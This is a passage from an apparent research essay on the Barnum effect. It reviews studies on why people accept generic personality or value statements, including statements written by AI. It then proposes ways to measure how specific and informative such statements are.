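The supposed method and author of the text seem to matter less. Richards and Merrens gave 74 people the same stock profile and told each of them it came from an inkblot test, an interview or a personality inventory. It was rated a good or excellent description by 90% of the inkblot group, 80% of the interview group and 74% of the inventory group. With about 25 people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance. The interview result is striking for anyone who runs AI interviews, because 80% of that group approved of a text that used nothing they had said.

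Ratings also barely changed when people were told that a computer, a psychologist or an inexperienced student had analysed their test. Dickson and Kelly's review lists one large gap, an average of 2.37 for a profile from a student and 3.48 for the same profile from a psychologist or a computer. It reports that the difference wasn't statistically significant, which is hard to believe with 29 people in each group, so the 2.37 is probably a misprint. However, people accepted an unfavourable profile more readily from someone of high status.

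Each participant in Lee and colleagues' experiment rated predictions that supposedly came from an AI, from astrology and from a personality test. They found the AI's predictions about as credible as the personality test's, and rated the astrological ones 0.66 points lower on validity. People who already had a positive attitude towards AI also found its predictions more valid. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that an endorsement rate depends partly on who agrees to take part in an AI study.

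People may answer differently when researchers ask them about the source directly. In *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, 349 people imagined getting feedback from a human therapist and from an AI before a trial of online therapy, and 74% rated the human feedback as more credible. They hadn't read any feedback yet, so they were judging therapists and AI in general. Patients' symptoms later turned out much the same with either source.

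### Hedged statements

None of the studies in the earlier sections compares a value statement containing "sometimes" or "tends to" with the same statement without it. The experiments on personality feedback discussed here don't isolate hedges either, although their stock profiles contain many. One common type, which Sundberg called double-headed, covers two opposite possibilities. Forer's sketch, for example, told students that at times they are sociable and at other times reserved. Of his 39 students, 34 marked that statement as true.

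Students in Forer's study accepted hedged statements only slightly more often than others. Six of his 13 statements contain a hedge such as "at times", "generally" or "tend to", and an average of 31 students marked these as true, compared with 29 for the other seven. The comparison is crude, and the difference depends on what counts as a hedge. The least popular statement, about unrealistic aspirations, had two hedges ("some of" and "tend to be"), so hedging probably can't make people accept a claim they dislike.

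Still, there is a logical reason to expect hedges to raise acceptance. Anyone who always speaks up also sometimes speaks up, so the hedged version in the first table is true of everyone the unhedged version fits, and of many others. People don't read statements that literally, though, so someone who always speaks up might reject "sometimes" as too weak.

A hedge can be accurate rather than evasive. If the woman speaks up to her brother but not to her mother, "sometimes" is more accurate than a flat claim, and "with your brother, but not with your mother" is more accurate still. Removing every hedge would make some statements false, so an experiment should compare the hedged version with one that gives the exception and one that has neither.

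### Statements in the person's own words

People may accept a statement because they recognise their own phrases in it. The closest evidence concerns social media posts. In *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (Davoudi, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), four language models wrote posts in the style of 19 Twitter users, using 50 of each person's real posts as examples. Each user then rated 20 of the posts written in their style, five from each model, with two of their real posts hidden among them, on a scale from "definitely not me" to "definitely me".

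Seven of the 19 didn't say "probably me" or "definitely me" to at least one of their own posts. The researchers excluded them because they considered their answers unreliable. This was reasonable, but people write things that don't sound like them, so some of the seven may have been answering carefully. The remaining 12 recognised themselves in 70% of the AI's posts.

The researchers also measured how many words each model's posts shared with the real posts in its instructions. The table compares this overlap with the ratings.

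| Model | Word overlap with the person's posts | Posts rated "probably me" or "definitely me" (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.29 | 44 |
| DeepSeek | 0.26 | 39 |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 41 |
| Gemini | 0.21 | 44 |

The study by Davoudi and colleagues provides almost no evidence on whether reusing people's words raises acceptance. They suggest that reuse makes a post feel more authentic, because Llama came first on both measures, but they accept that paraphrasing can also work. Gemini reused the fewest words and did just as well, and the difference between 44 and 39 posts is small enough to be due to chance. The overlap scores come from posts written for 383 other users, so nobody knows how much the posts that the participants rated had in common with their own.

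*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI either did or didn't adapt its style to people it was helping make a decision. Adapting the style had no detectable effect on any of eight ratings, including how likeable the AI was and how much people trusted it. Using information about the person's situation raised only one rating, how much people felt the AI had influenced their decision (from 4.46 to 5.20). The experiment didn't test descriptions of the participants, but it is a reason not to assume that people always respond better to a familiar style.

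Even if reusing people's words raises acceptance, it changes what they are agreeing to. Suppose the model wrote to the woman, "You would rather your brother hated you for a month than lost his house." She would agree at once because she had just said it. Her agreement would show that the model had copied her correctly, but not that it understood why she did it or knew whether she would do the same for a friend.

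Copied phrases can also hide a change of meaning. If the model wrote that she would rather people hated her than made mistakes, most of the words would be hers, but the claim would be far broader and probably false. A careful test would compare paraphrases with versions in the person's own words, including some in each style that misstate the person's view. If people caught fewer errors in the versions that used their own words, familiar wording would be making mistakes harder to notice.

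### Strength and scope

None of these studies varies how strong a statement is or how many situations it covers while keeping the rest the same. Forer gave a theoretical reason to think both matter. He argued that everyone has nearly every trait to some degree, so people differ in how strong each trait is and how it ranks against their others. On this view, a statement that mentions honesty without giving it a rank or a limit doesn't distinguish one person from another.

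The available anecdotes fit this. Participants in the study by Yun and colleagues could dispute the strength of a value only because the chart gave a number. The woman with the "Religious Adherence" card objected to its scope because she wanted it to apply only to Christians. She would have had less to object to if the card had listed faith as something she cares about, without instructing a chatbot.

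Someone who agrees that "honesty matters to you" hasn't said what they would give up for it. The specific statement about the woman is informative because its last clause, "even if they only want your support", identifies what she is willing to sacrifice. It is also the part she is most likely to dispute. Deleting such clauses would probably increase agreement, but each agreement would provide less information about the person's values.

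### Acceptance against information

In a 1984 experiment by Harris and Greene, which Dickson and Kelly also review, participants rated feedback based on their real results from a personality inventory, feedback based on the reverse of those results, and a stock profile. They rated the stock profile as more accurate than their real results, but less individual. A researcher who used accuracy ratings to choose between these texts would therefore have picked the stock profile, which contained no information about any particular participant.

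Their result doesn't isolate the effect of generality, since the stock profile may also have been more flattering, and real test results contain errors. But a project that compares prompts for an AI has the same problem, because the statements can differ in generality, flattery and accuracy all at once. The British writers in the last section also accepted AI text less often when it was truer to their stance.

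The discrimination gap shows what a project loses. Suppose researchers show each person either their own statement or a decoy, with equal probability. If the person accepts it, the chance that it was their own is:

chance that it was their own = E(own) / (E(own) + E(decoy))

The table uses invented numbers for a general and a specific style of statement.

| | General | Specific |
|---|---|---|
| People who accept their own statement | 98% | 70% |
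| People who accept a decoy | 95% | 10% |
| Discrimination gap | 3 points | 60 points |
| Chance that an accepted statement was the person's own | 51% | 88% |

A project that chose a style by endorsement rate would pick the general one, even though a yes to a general statement is hardly better than a coin toss at showing whose statement it was. Real studies will rarely be this extreme, but even a merely agreeable decoy can do well, as the random answers did in the study by Yun and colleagues.

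General statements also predict people's decisions poorly. Suppose a friend of the woman is about to buy a flat with serious damp and asks her only whether she likes the view. The specific statement predicts that the woman will mention the damp, while the general one fits whether she mentions it or not. Researchers could measure this by asking a model, or someone who doesn't know the person, to use the statement to predict the person's choices in new situations. They should collect the real choices before the person reads the statement, because reading it may influence them. In a 1974 experiment, people who had read an astrological profile that called them dominant later rated themselves as more dominant.

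A true statement about a common value will fit many people, and making it more distinctive would make it less accurate. Some projects also need a text that many people can share. Canonical cards serve that purpose, so it may be a success that 95% of people felt well represented by theirs, even if the cards are broad. Breadth is a defect when a text is presented as representing one person in particular, or when a group statement is so vague that it hides disagreement.

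Statements can also be specific and still be accepted if people are offered several, as in the abortion study. An AI could likewise use one person's interview to write several competing accounts of why they acted as they did. The woman could choose between accounts about protecting her brother, honesty and money, or reject them all. Her choice would be more informative than a yes to any one account alone.

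People can also judge how general a statement is when asked. In 1977 Greene asked students whether a stock profile described them accurately and whether it described them as unique individuals. They said it was accurate but would suit their classmates equally well. But in a 1976 study, first-year psychology students couldn't tell whether a real or a stock sketch was more informative, though clinical psychology students could. A simpler question might work better, such as how many of ten people you know the statement would also fit. If most people answered "nine", their acceptance would be little evidence that the statement described them in particular.
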